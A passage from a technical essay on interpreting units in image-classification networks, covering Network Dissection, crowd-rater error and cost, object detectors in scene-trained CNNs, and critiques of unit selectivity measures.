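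*Network Dissection* replaced the workers with a program and a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to scenes. The concepts came from datasets of images that people had already labelled, mostly by outlining things in them. The program compares a unit's active regions with the labelled regions for every concept and names the unit after the best match, if the match is good enough. The list's makers had merged synonyms and removed words for position, such as "left" and "top", along with 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for a car. The program judges every network by the same rule, without the need to pay workers for each additional unit. But a unit that responds to something not on the list gets a low score, even if its theme would be clear to a person.

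The two methods sometimes give the same unit different names. For one conv4 unit in Places-CNN, a person wrote "windows" and the program assigned "chequered". For another, the person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program assigned "crosswalk". A crosswalk is made of horizontal lines, so both of these names can fit the pictures. To choose between them, one would have to check whether the unit also responds to window blinds.

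Zhou, Bau and colleagues asked raters to judge both the human labels and the program's. Raters saw 15 highlighted images and a phrase, without knowing where the phrase came from, and answered yes or no to whether it described most of the images. They accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the program's in conv5, and 82% and 37% in conv1. The program did worse in conv1 partly because its list had too few colour and texture terms to describe the early units. The comparison favours the human labels because it covers only units whose human description had already passed a check, which excludes any that the workers had described badly and the program had described well.

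Later methods returned to free text but had models write it. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people described each unit in seven networks, after passing a short qualification test. Their instructions warned that the highlighted regions might show several different things, which the 2014 task had not allowed for. The resulting system, MILAN, is a small network that writes such descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses a model trained to match images with text, and picks a name from the 20,000 most common English words without labelled examples of them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses language models to compose the description. People still judged the results in the last two projects, where crowd workers rated on a five-point scale how well a description fitted the ten images that activated a unit most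 strongly.

### How often raters are wrong

Judges also make mistakes, and for a long time nobody had measured how many. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* by showing Mechanical Turk workers ImageNet photographs whose labels were already known. The workers saw 15 pictures at a time and selected all those containing a named thing, such as a lizard. The researchers picked five units with clear concepts, and nine workers judged each of 300 images. About 13% of the answers disagreed with the known label.

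An error rate of 13% makes the kind of measurement used in 2014 moderately less accurate. Suppose 50 of a unit's 60 images truly fit its theme, and the worker misjudges each image with a probability of 0.13. The worker will accept an average of 50 × 0.87 + 10 × 0.13 = 44.8 images, giving a precision of 0.75 instead of 0.83. That unit would fail the cut-off more often than not. A unit with 60 fitting images would still pass easily, at about 0.87. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 2014 workers were judging images against a name they had chosen themselves. Still, it suggests that careless marking lowered the scores of some good units, although the freedom to choose a broad name raised the scores of others.

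The damage is much greater when the concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to check a description against all of a unit's activations, not just the strongest. They used the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named thing:

ρ = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐ σ꜀), summed over N images

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the thing described and 0 otherwise, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations. A good description has a high ρ because the unit is more active on images that contain the thing.

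If 50 photographs out of 50,000 contain a lizard, a worker with a 13% error rate who goes through all of them will correctly select about 44 of the lizard photographs and wrongly select about 6,500 others. Fewer than 1% of the selected photographs will show a lizard. A unit that was equally active on exactly the 50 lizard photographs and inactive on the rest would have a correlation of 1 with the true labels, but only about 0.07 with the worker's labels.

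Asking more workers reduces the noise but is expensive. At $0.004 per judgement, three judgements on each of 50,000 images cost $600 for a single unit and a single description. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this cost in two ways.

The first was to choose more informative images. Ninety photographs drawn at random from the 50,000 would usually contain no lizard, which would make the correlation impossible to estimate. Importance sampling is more likely to draw the images that contribute most to the sum in ρ, such as photographs with both a high activation and a lizard. The researchers didn't know in advance which photographs contained lizards, so they estimated this with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that was 100 times more likely to be drawn than under random sampling counts for one hundredth as much,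 which keeps the estimate right on average. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images.

The second was to treat the workers' answers as evidence instead of counting votes. Let p be the probability, before anyone answers, that the thing is in the picture, and η the workers' error rate. If y out of m workers say yes, Bayes' rule gives

P(present) = p · (1 − η)^y · η^(m−y) / [p · (1 − η)^y · η^(m−y) + (1 − p) · η^y · (1 − η)^(m−y)]

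If η = 0.13 and a rare concept, such as a lizard, has p = 0.01, two yes answers give a probability of only 0.31 that the lizard is present, because two mistakes on a picture without a lizard are more likely than a lizard appearing. A majority vote would still record it as present. If SigLIP's estimate for the picture were p = 0.5, the same two answers would raise the probability to 0.98. Using SigLIP's estimates as p reduced the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

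With both methods, Oikarinen and colleagues needed 90 images and two workers per image, which cost $0.72 per description. Their full study covered 1,000 pairs of a unit and a description and cost $720. They estimate that random sampling and ordinary vote-counting would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy.

The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), revised these figures. It repeated the test with ten units and 600 images for each, and the estimated error rate rose to about 23%. The paper now used 180 images and three workers, which raised the cost to $2,160, compared with roughly $90,000 without the two methods. The methods therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 40 instead of 150. The larger test is the better guide to how often such workers err, at least on ImageNet's categories.

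Some of the error comes from ambiguous pictures and labels rather than carelessness, and even experts sometimes disagreed. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports agreement between raters as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the same ten concepts in the test, the crowd workers scored 0.40 and three of the researchers scored 0.77. The crowd's agreement fell to between 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study, where the descriptions came from automatic methods and were often vague, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

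The main study compared five automatic naming methods on 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, which fits its descriptions to the whole range of a unit's activations, performed best. The methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute partly to their reliance on the images that activate a unit most strongly. However, Linear Explanations had an advantage because it used SigLIP to find its descriptions, and SigLIP also helped to judge them. When the researchers removed SigLIP's predictions from the Bayesian step, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network.

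Even the winner's average correlation was only about 0.2. Poor descriptions and noisy ratings explain some of that, but many units may have no short description. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so a worker asked for its common theme would have to leave one out. A few units in the vision transformer had correlations above 0.5. One seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

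## Which objects appeared, and why those

In pool5 of Places-CNN, Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. They counted 115 of the layer's 256 units as detecting no object, so these three categories account for about a fifth of the remaining 141.

The list for ImageNet-CNN is quite different, with 15 dog units and several more for parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. ImageNet's categories include many animals, so these units mostly follow the labels. The scene labels don't include lamps, so the scene-trained network's lamp units need another explanation.

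Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete for the 115 remaining units, or that these units may represent textures or parts that the network uses alongside objects. In the conv5 counts by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 80 of the 142 non-object units still had a theme that people could recognise, which gives some support to the second explanation. The difference between their total of 114 object units and the 141 here also shows how much the inventory depends on the counting rules.

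### Why one object gets several units

Zhou and colleagues found that each lamp unit responds to a particular type of lamp, and that the people units differ in the size or activity of the figures they respond to. A single filter has one fixed set of weights, so it can't easily match a table lamp, a chandelier and a street lamp, which look very different. Size matters too, because a face in close-up and a pedestrian across the street produce different patterns in the layers below.

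Separate units can also help the network classify scenes. A chandelier suggests a ballroom and a bedside lamp suggests a bedroom, so a single unit that responded equally to both would lose that information.

The number of units also affects how many concepts a network detects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256 and without the fully connected layers. Its units matched many more distinct concepts, although its accuracy on scenes was about half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few new concepts. The researchers suggest that either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts or only a limited number are useful for recognising scenes.

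A long list of detectors can cover few kinds of object. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that as many as 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts in the labelled test set match any unit.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also trained the original AlexNet three more times from new random weights. Each network had a similar number of concept units and of distinct concepts, so these counts were not peculiar to one training run. The counts don't show whether the same objects reappeared each time.

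### Frequent objects or informative ones

A scene network might learn units that detect beds because its training photographs contain many beds, or because a bed helps distinguish a bedroom from other places. Zhou and colleagues compared these explanations using 8,220 photographs from SUN in which people had labelled the objects throughout. The photographs came from the 205 scene categories that Places-CNN was trained on, about 40 per category, and none duplicated a Places image.

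Object counts in SUN roughly follow Zipf's law: the second most common object appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If frequency determined which units appear, the number of units per object should follow the same curve. The correlation between an object's count and its number of units was 0.54.

Zhou and colleagues then used the labels to measure how well each object class alone could classify scenes. They counted the scene categories for which each object was the best classifier. The correlation between this count and the number of units detecting each object was 0.84. The count accounts for 71% of the variance in the number of units and object frequency accounts for 29%, but these shares overlap and can't be added. They concluded that the network largely identifies the most discriminative objects by itself.

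They don't describe the classifier they used, but a simple version shows what such a score measures. Take the rule "call it a bedroom if it contains a bed" and test it on equal numbers of bedrooms and other scenes. For an object o and a scene category s, the accuracy is

A = ½ · P(o | s) + ½ · (1 − P(o | not s)) = ½ + ½ · [P(o | s) − P(o | not s)]

where P(o | s) is the share of photographs of that category that contain the object. Only the difference between the two shares matters. Here are three objects with invented numbers:

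| Object | Share of bedrooms | Share of other scenes | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |
| Wall | 95% | 90% | 52.5% |
| Alarm clock | 4% | 0% | 52.0% |

Walls are the most common object in bedrooms, but using them to identify bedrooms is barely more accurate than chance. A rule based on alarm clocks would miss 96% of bedrooms, even though alarm clocks appear in no other scene.

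These objects would rank differently by diagnosticity, which *Statistics of high-level scene context* defines as the probability of the scene category given the object, P(s | o). The alarm clock gets a perfect score on this measure. However, the paper warns that the measure overrates rare objects. Nearly a quarter of the labelled objects in its collection occurred only once, so they seemed to predict their scene with certainty. An accuracy score avoids this problem by also counting the bedrooms without an alarm clock.

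An object's diagnosticity shows how hard it is to choose among all 205 categories. Suppose the categories are equally common, and a bed appears in 90% of bedroom photographs and 5% of the photographs in each of the other 204 categories. The probability that a photograph with a bed shows a bedroom is then 0.90/(0.90 + 204 × 0.05), or about 8%. That is far above the 0.5% probability without knowing about the bed, but the network still needs other evidence to choose "bedroom".

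People seem to rely on a similar combination of properties. *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* found that the objects that best help people recognise a scene's category are frequent in that category and rare in competing ones.

### How scene labels can produce a bed unit

The same invented numbers show why training would favour beds over walls. Consider a small network that only has to separate bedrooms from other scenes, using a single unit. The unit's activation h is 1 when a bed is visible and 0 otherwise, and the network computes the probability of "bedroom" as

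p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + c))

where v is the weight on the unit and c a constant. Let y be 1 for a bedroom and 0 for any other scene. With the usual measure of error, a training step changes v in proportion to the average of (y − p) · h over the photographs.

If v and c start at about zero, p is about ½ for every photograph. With equal numbers of bedrooms and other scenes, the average for a bed unit is

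½ · ½ · 0.90 − ½ · ½ · 0.05 = 0.2125

For a wall unit it is ½ · ½ · 0.95 − ½ · ½ · 0.90 = 0.0125. The weight on the bed unit therefore grows 17 times as fast at first.

The weights inside the unit change as well. The correction from each photograph is proportional to (y − p) · v, so a larger v means a larger correction. When v is positive, the correction raises the unit's activation on bedrooms and lowers it on other scenes. A filter that responds slightly more to beds than to other things can become a better bed detector this way, even though the photographs are labeled only by scene. The wall unit's v stays close to zero, so it receives almost no correction.

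In Places-CNN, two fully connected layers and 205 category scores lie between pool5 and the error, so the real process is more complicated. But a bed unit can still receive corrections from images of bedrooms, hotel rooms and dormitories. Units for an object that helps identify many categories receive more corrections, which would explain why objects that are the best cue for more categories tend to have more units.

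### Weaknesses of the correlations

The correlation of 0.84 could depend heavily on a few objects. In an invented example, nine objects each have one to three units and are the best clue for one to three scene categories, with every combination appearing once. Adding buildings, with 15 units and 15 categories, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.96. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, would be only 0.29. Zhou and colleagues do not report a rank correlation.

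The uncertainty in these correlations also depends on the number of object classes. Zhou and colleagues plot the 50 most common objects but don't state how many classes they used for the correlations. With 50 classes, the standard 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for frequency and 0.73 to 0.91 for informativeness. With 20, they would widen to 0.13 to 0.79 and 0.63 to 0.94, and would overlap. Even these intervals assume smoother data than the actual counts, in which a few objects have many units and most have few or none.

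Mistakes in matching workers' descriptions to SUN's object names by hand might also have skewed the comparison. A worker who sees patches of blank wall may write "beige" or "smooth surface", and the unit is then left out of the object count. That would undercount units for common backgrounds and make frequency look like a worse explanation than it is.

A more basic difficulty is that frequency and informativeness are entangled. An object that appears in very few photographs can't be the best clue to many scene categories. To find out whether frequency matters apart from informativeness, one can compute a partial correlation, which removes what the two have in common:

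r(u, f | i) = (r_uf − r_ui · r_fi) / √[(1 − r_ui²)(1 − r_fi²)]

Here u is the number of units, f the frequency and i the informativeness, so r_uf is 0.54 and r_ui is 0.84. Zhou and colleagues don't report r_fi, the correlation between frequency and informativeness, so the published figures don't show whether frequency matters apart from informativeness. If r_fi were 0.64, the partial correlation between u and f, controlling for i, would be about zero, and frequency would add almost nothing. If r_fi were 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and frequency would add a good deal.

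### The inventory in a deeper network

In 2020, Bau and colleagues made a new inventory of units in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 scene categories. They named the units by matching, as in *Network Dissection*, but used a second network instead of people to outline the objects, parts, materials and colours in each photograph. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the unit's active region and the outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

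At an IoU of at least 4%, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. The main result of 2014 was that training on scene labels produces units for many kinds of object, and several units for some of them. That result therefore also holds in a deeper network with more categories and a different naming method.

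These figures can't be used to compare how many objects VGG-16 and AlexNet learned, because the 51 are distinct classes while the 141 in Places-CNN are units. The outlining network also limits what the method can find. The network can recognise 335 object classes, but its average IoU with human outlines is only 23.4%, so a good unit may score poorly because the reference outline is wrong. Bau and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between frequency and informativeness.

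### Changing the labels

The clearest way to separate the explanations would be to train networks on the same photographs with different labels. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with artificial images, each showing one object with a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained AlexNet to name one of the three properties, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover each property from the upper layers.

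The property the network had to name became easier to recover than before training, unless it was already at the maximum. The other two properties became harder to recover, though the classifier still did better than chance. The images were the same in each case, so how often a property appeared can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the labels determine what a network of this kind strengthens, although the evidence is about whole layers, not single units.

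Usefulness for predicting the label does not fully explain which properties a network represents. In a further test, when shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the trained network represented colour much more clearly, and shape was sometimes harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture were equally predictive, the network represented shape more clearly. In both cases, the favoured property was the one that was easier to recover from the untrained network. In separate tests on strings of binary numbers, an easy clue sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied predictiveness and ease of extraction independently and also found that ease can outweigh predictiveness.

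The SUN test doesn't account for how easily a network can detect each object. Zhou and colleagues calculated informativeness from labels made by people, who can easily spot both a bed and a pair of pillows. If both objects identify bedrooms about equally well, a network may develop units for whichever its filters can detect more easily.

In *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017), Owens, Wu and colleagues used labels derived from sound instead of scene labels. They sorted the soundtracks of 360,000 videos into 30 groups by their average acoustic properties and trained an AlexNet-type network to predict the group from a single frame. Crowd workers then named the conv5 units, much as they had for Zhou and colleagues. A unit counted as an object detector if at least 60% of the 60 images that activated it most contained the object.

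| | Trained on sound groups | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| Object units, out of 256 | 91 | 117 |
| Units for objects with a characteristic sound | 49 | 26 |

The sound network had more units for people, babies and waterfalls, as one would expect if networks learn the objects that help with their task. But the photographs had changed as well as the labels, and home videos contain a lot of babies, so how often objects appeared in the photographs could explain some of the difference. One of the researchers also decided which objects counted as having a characteristic sound.

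Owens and colleagues checked how much the list of objects depends on the images used to examine the units. They had used video frames to find the 91 object units in the sound network. When they used photographs from SUN and ImageNet instead, they found 67, and baby units made up a smaller share. Zhou and colleagues used a similar mixture of SUN and ImageNet photographs in 2014, so their list may also underrepresent objects that are rare in those collections.

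### Retraining a network on new photographs

Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on the 365 scene categories, and tracked how individual units changed. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When they instead retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

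So the same unit can come to detect something else when the task changes. What it detected before also matters, because 139 of the 256 units kept their concept in the move to scenes. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to something similar in shape, 31 in texture and 18 in colour. A white dog and a waterfall are both pale, irregular areas, so adapting the old filter would have taken less change than training one from scratch. As in the sound experiment, both the photographs and the labels had changed.

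Units can also switch objects during training on one task. In Places-CNN, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found two units that first responded to roads and later switched, one to cars and the other to airplanes. Object units started to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 photographs each, or roughly one pass through the training set.

### Removing an object from the training data

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image with a visible face from ImageNet and trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 photographs in 736 categories. Two conv5 units still responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 other kinds of object. Five more networks trained the same way each had one or two such units.

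Two face units appeared in a network trained without examples of faces. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects can be combined to represent a face. The units' preference for faces was weak, however. On average they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next best category, while an ordinary ImageNet network had four face units with an average ratio of 3.63. The ordinary network had trained on about twice as many photographs, which may account for part of the difference.

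In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined AlexNet with random weights, before any training. They counted each position on a feature map as a separate unit and found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in conv5 responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. They also found units that responded selectively to 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Objects with a simple shape that differed clearly from the rest tended to have more of these units. Training therefore starts with some weak detectors that arose by chance, and with more for some objects than for others.

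Baek and colleagues then trained the network on three sets of photographs. Training lowered selectivity for faces when the set contained no recognisable faces, and also with ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face category. It raised selectivity when they added face images to the set. This suggests that seeing an object is not enough to strengthen a detector, as the explanation based on usefulness predicts. The result seems at odds with that of Xu and colleagues, whose network trained on ordinary ImageNet had much sharper face units than their network trained without faces. But the two teams defined units differently, and Baek and colleagues compared each trained network with an untrained one, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

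### Frequency when usefulness is equal

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the effect of a feature's frequency while holding its usefulness constant. They trained small networks to detect several independent features of binary strings, with a separate output for each feature. Some features were present in 50% of the strings and others in 10%. The networks learned to detect all of them perfectly, but the common features explained more of the variation in the internal activations than rare features of equal difficulty.

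Part of that difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature that is either 0 or 1 and present with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Even if the network responded equally strongly to both features, the common one would explain nearly three times as much variation. Lampinen and colleagues give another reason, that common features affect more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. In a related test, a feature learned first tended to take up more of the final representation. Frequency could therefore influence which of several equally informative objects get units, though nobody has shown this for beds and lamps.

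Theoretical models combine frequency and usefulness into one quantity. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), features compete for a limited number of clean units according to their importance, which reflects how common they are, how well they predict the answer and how relevant they are to the task. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a much simpler network and finds that many features either get a full dimension of their own or are ignored, depending on how much they reduce the error. If scene networks behave similarly, an object that is slightly too rare or too uninformative would get no unit instead of a weak one. That would fit the VGG-16 inventory, in which 51 of the 335 object classes had a matching unit, though some classes may be missing only because their reference outlines were poor.

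## How reliably a unit detects its object

A crowd worker's label describes only the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. If the unit is a detector, its activation should also show whether a new photograph contains the object, and where. Zhou and colleagues tested this on SUN photographs in which people had outlined the objects by hand.

### Finding objects while naming the scene

Places-CNN computes the feature maps of all 256 pool5 units while predicting the scene label. A program can mark each unit's active region, as was done for the crowd workers, and label it with the word the workers chose for that unit. A single pass through the network then gives both a scene label, such as "bedroom", and boxes around objects, such as the bed and the lamp. Other systems of the time ran a network repeatedly on different parts of the picture, or used networks trained with object labels.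 With Places-CNN, people still have to supply the words, but only once per unit instead of once per photograph.

Zhou and colleagues scored the marked regions by their IoU with the outlines, and the activations by average precision, which measures how well they rank pictures that contain the object above those that don't. Suppose four photographs contain a bed, and they come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th when a program sorts a collection by the bed unit's activation. The shares of bed photographs down to those four places are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and their average is 81%. The published examples are:

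| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |

The result for beds is impressive. The others are harder to judge because a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of photographs that contain the object, and Zhou and colleagues do not give these baselines. The 34.4% for washing machines is far above chance if one photograph in a hundred contains one, but the 47.2% for buildings is only a modest improvement if a third of the photographs contain one.

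The overlaps are low partly because the marked regions are coarse. If a bed fills a quarter of the picture, one 72-pixel square placed entirely on the bed has an IoU of only 40%. Coarseness can't account for the 3.2% overlap for billiard tables, so the marked regions must often miss the table or mark something else. Average precision is still higher for billiard tables than for sofas. The activations for billiard tables are more useful for picking out the right photographs than for outlining the table.

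### An airplane unit without airplane labels

Six years later, Bau and colleagues tested unit 150, in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 network, on photographs not used in training. Five of the network's 365 scene categories relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these categories don't always show an airplane, and the labels don't indicate whether one is present. The unit nevertheless matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%.

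That number is better than it sounds, because the method limits how high it can go. Each unit's threshold leaves it active at 1% of all positions in the test photographs. If airplanes fill 0.1% of the total area, even a perfect airplane unit can't score above 10%, because nine tenths of its active region must lie outside the airplanes. For very common objects, the active region is too small. If buildings fill 15% of the area, a building unit can cover at most a fifteenth of them, which caps its IoU at about 7%.

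The second test used ImageNet, which has two airplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane". Bau and colleagues classified a photograph as showing an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule distinguished airplanes from ImageNet's other categories with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs that pass the threshold and the share of other photographs that fail it, so guessing gives 50%.

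This is good evidence that the unit responds to more than the airfields it was trained on, since ImageNet photographs usually focus on a single object. The background may still contribute, because airplanes tend to appear against sky or tarmac. A stricter test would compare the unit's response to airplanes with its response to birds, kites and empty runways.

### From single units to class activation maps

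Locating objects from the convolutional layers soon became a general method. AlexNet's fully connected layers discard position, so a program can see where a unit is active but not which part of the picture supports the final category. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed those layers. In their networks, each unit of the last convolutional layer passes on one number, its activation summed over all positions, and the score for a category c is a weighted sum of these numbers:

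S(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · Σ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the activation of unit k at position (x, y), and wₖ(c) is the weight of that unit for the category. Because both steps are sums, their order doesn't matter. Adding up the units first gives a number for every position,

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · fₖ(x, y)

which is that position's contribution to the score. This grid is the class activation map. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it shows where the evidence for "hen" lies, which is mostly on the bird's head.

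The researchers drew a box around the largest area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. They tested these boxes on ImageNet's localisation task, where a guess is correct only if it names the right category and its box overlaps the true one by at least half. With five guesses allowed, a version of GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of photographs, or 37.1% with more elaborate rules for choosing boxes. AlexNet trained with boxes drawn by people failed on 34.2%, and GoogLeNet trained with such boxes, the fairer comparison, failed on 26.7%.

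Class activation maps support the claim that convolutional layers retain information about where objects are. They are weaker evidence about single units in scene-trained networks, because each map adds up many units and these networks were trained on object labels. When researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise actions from an object network's activations, the map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush, which the classifier had not been trained to locate.

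### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, conclude that networks of this kind have none. They object to judging a unit by its strongest images, and propose measures that psychologists use for any yes-or-no detector. For a given threshold,

h = photographs of the object that pass ÷ all photographs of the object

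f = other photographs that pass ÷ all other photographs

informedness = h − f

Informedness is the hit rate h minus the false-alarm rate f. It is 1 if the threshold perfectly separates images with the object from images without it, and 0 if the same share of each group exceeds the threshold. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale, ½ + ½(h − f). The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% therefore corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

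The strictest standard is the grandmother cell. Gale and colleagues require every image of the class to activate such a unit more than any image outside the class does. Bowers and colleagues had found grandmother cells in small recurrent networks that recalled lists of words, including a unit for the letter "j".

Gale and colleagues ran all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7 and found no grandmother cells.

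The main example is an fc6 unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Monarchs appear in 59 of its 60 strongest images, a precision of 0.98, well above the 75% cut-off from 2014. But the collection contains 1,241 monarch photographs, so only 5% of them are among those 60. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

The low hit rate partly reflects how the threshold was set. Only 60 photographs can pass a threshold set at the 60th strongest activation, so even a perfect grandmother cell for monarchs would have a hit rate of 4.8%. A better test is to lower the threshold until a photograph of something else passes, and count the monarch photographs that passed before it. The best unit in the sample, another monarch unit in fc7, found 8% of the monarch photographs this way. The other 92% activated it less strongly than at least one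 photograph of something else.

At the threshold that maximizes informedness, the fc6 unit scores 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above this threshold do not show monarchs, but their other numbers imply a slightly lower share. The unit is inactive for 72 monarch photographs, so its hit rate is at most 94.2%. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 12%, and at most 98.7% of the photographs above the threshold can show something else. Gale and colleagues also call the reported 99% a "false alarm rate", but they define the false-alarm rate, f, as the share of non-monarch photographs that are above the threshold.

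### How rarity changes the result

A unit can pass most monarchs, reject most other photographs, and still be wrong nearly every time it is active. Suppose its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 8%, which gives the same informedness of 0.82:

| Photographs tested | Monarchs that pass | Others that pass | Monarchs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 monarchs and 1,000 others | 900 | 80 | 92% |
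| 1,241 monarchs and 720,295 others | 1,117 | 57,624 | 2% |

The unit behaves in the same way in both rows. In the second, there are 580 other photographs for every monarch, so 8% of them far outnumber 90% of the monarchs. In general, if a share π of the photographs contains the object, the share of active photographs that contain it is

P(object | active) = π·h / [π·h + (1 − π)·f]

The airplane unit would do no better on the full collection, where airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If its errors were evenly split, it would respond above its threshold to 85.6% of airplane photographs (h) and 14.4% of the others (f), and only about 1.2% of the photographs above the threshold would show an airplane. The same unit can therefore score about 86% on one paper's measure and about 1% on another's, even if both papers agree about how it responds.

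A balanced test measures how well the unit separates the object from everything else, regardless of how common the object is. How often the object is present when the unit is active depends on the mix of photographs, and an unbalanced test measures this for a particular mix. Someone who wants to label pictures "airplane" when unit 150 is active needs an unbalanced test that matches their own collection. In a collection of airport photographs, where airplanes are common, the label would usually be right.

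Units like these can still be useful in a distributed code. In the monarch example, an active unit multiplies the odds of a monarch by 90/8, or about 11, raising them from 1 in 580 to 1 in 52. If three such units were active and their errors were independent, the odds would rise to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Real units share inputs, so their errors are probably not independent and the gain would be smaller.

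High informedness also differs from selectivity for a rare object. A unit with a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 0.08% has an informedness of only 0.51, well below the monarch unit's. Yet in Gale and colleagues' collection, slightly more than half of the photographs that activate it would be monarchs.

### Bus units in scene networks

The monarch unit comes from a network trained on objects, so it doesn't directly test the claim about scenes. Gale and colleagues also tested units that *Network Dissection*'s method had labeled "bus", some of them in networks trained on the 365 scene categories. They used the first 100 images from each ImageNet category. School buses, trolleybuses and minibuses made up 300 of the 100,000 images, or 0.3%.

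The scene-trained VGG-16 had seven bus units. Of the 100 images that activated the best unit most, 53 were buses, about 177 times the 0.3 expected on average in a random sample of 100. The other six units had between 8 and 45. Gale and colleagues take these counts as evidence of low selectivity, because buses made up less than 75% of the top 100 images for every unit. The best unit's average activation was 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else. It was active to some degree for 99% of the buses, but also for 49% of the other images.

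In GoogLeNet trained on the same scene categories, 17 units were labeled "bus". The best had 41 buses in its top 100 images, while eight had five or fewer and one had none. A GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had 25 bus units, and the one with the highest IoU also had no buses in its top 100. Calling that unit a bus detector is clearly wrong, at least for ImageNet photographs. The critique is therefore convincing about many of the labels, but less so about the strongest unit in each scene network.

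Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the top-100 threshold, the best VGG-16 unit meets the second condition, with 53 hits and 47 false alarms. It fails the first because it misses 247 of the 300 buses, but any unit would fail it at a threshold that admits only 100 images. To meet both conditions, the unit would need a lower threshold that admits at least 151 buses and fewer other images than buses. The published numbers are not enough to determine whether such a threshold exists.

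### What the labels leave out

The 2014 raters looked at cut-out regions and chose their own word for what they saw. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's category for the whole photograph and reported precision as the largest share of a unit's top images that belonged to a single category. This can seriously underrate a unit that detects something broader than one category. ImageNet has separate categories for more than a hundred dog breeds, so a unit whose 60 strongest images were all dogs, spread over 20 breeds, might have a precision of 10%. A 2014 rater would have written "dog" and accepted all 60. Units for heads, legs or wheels have the same problem.

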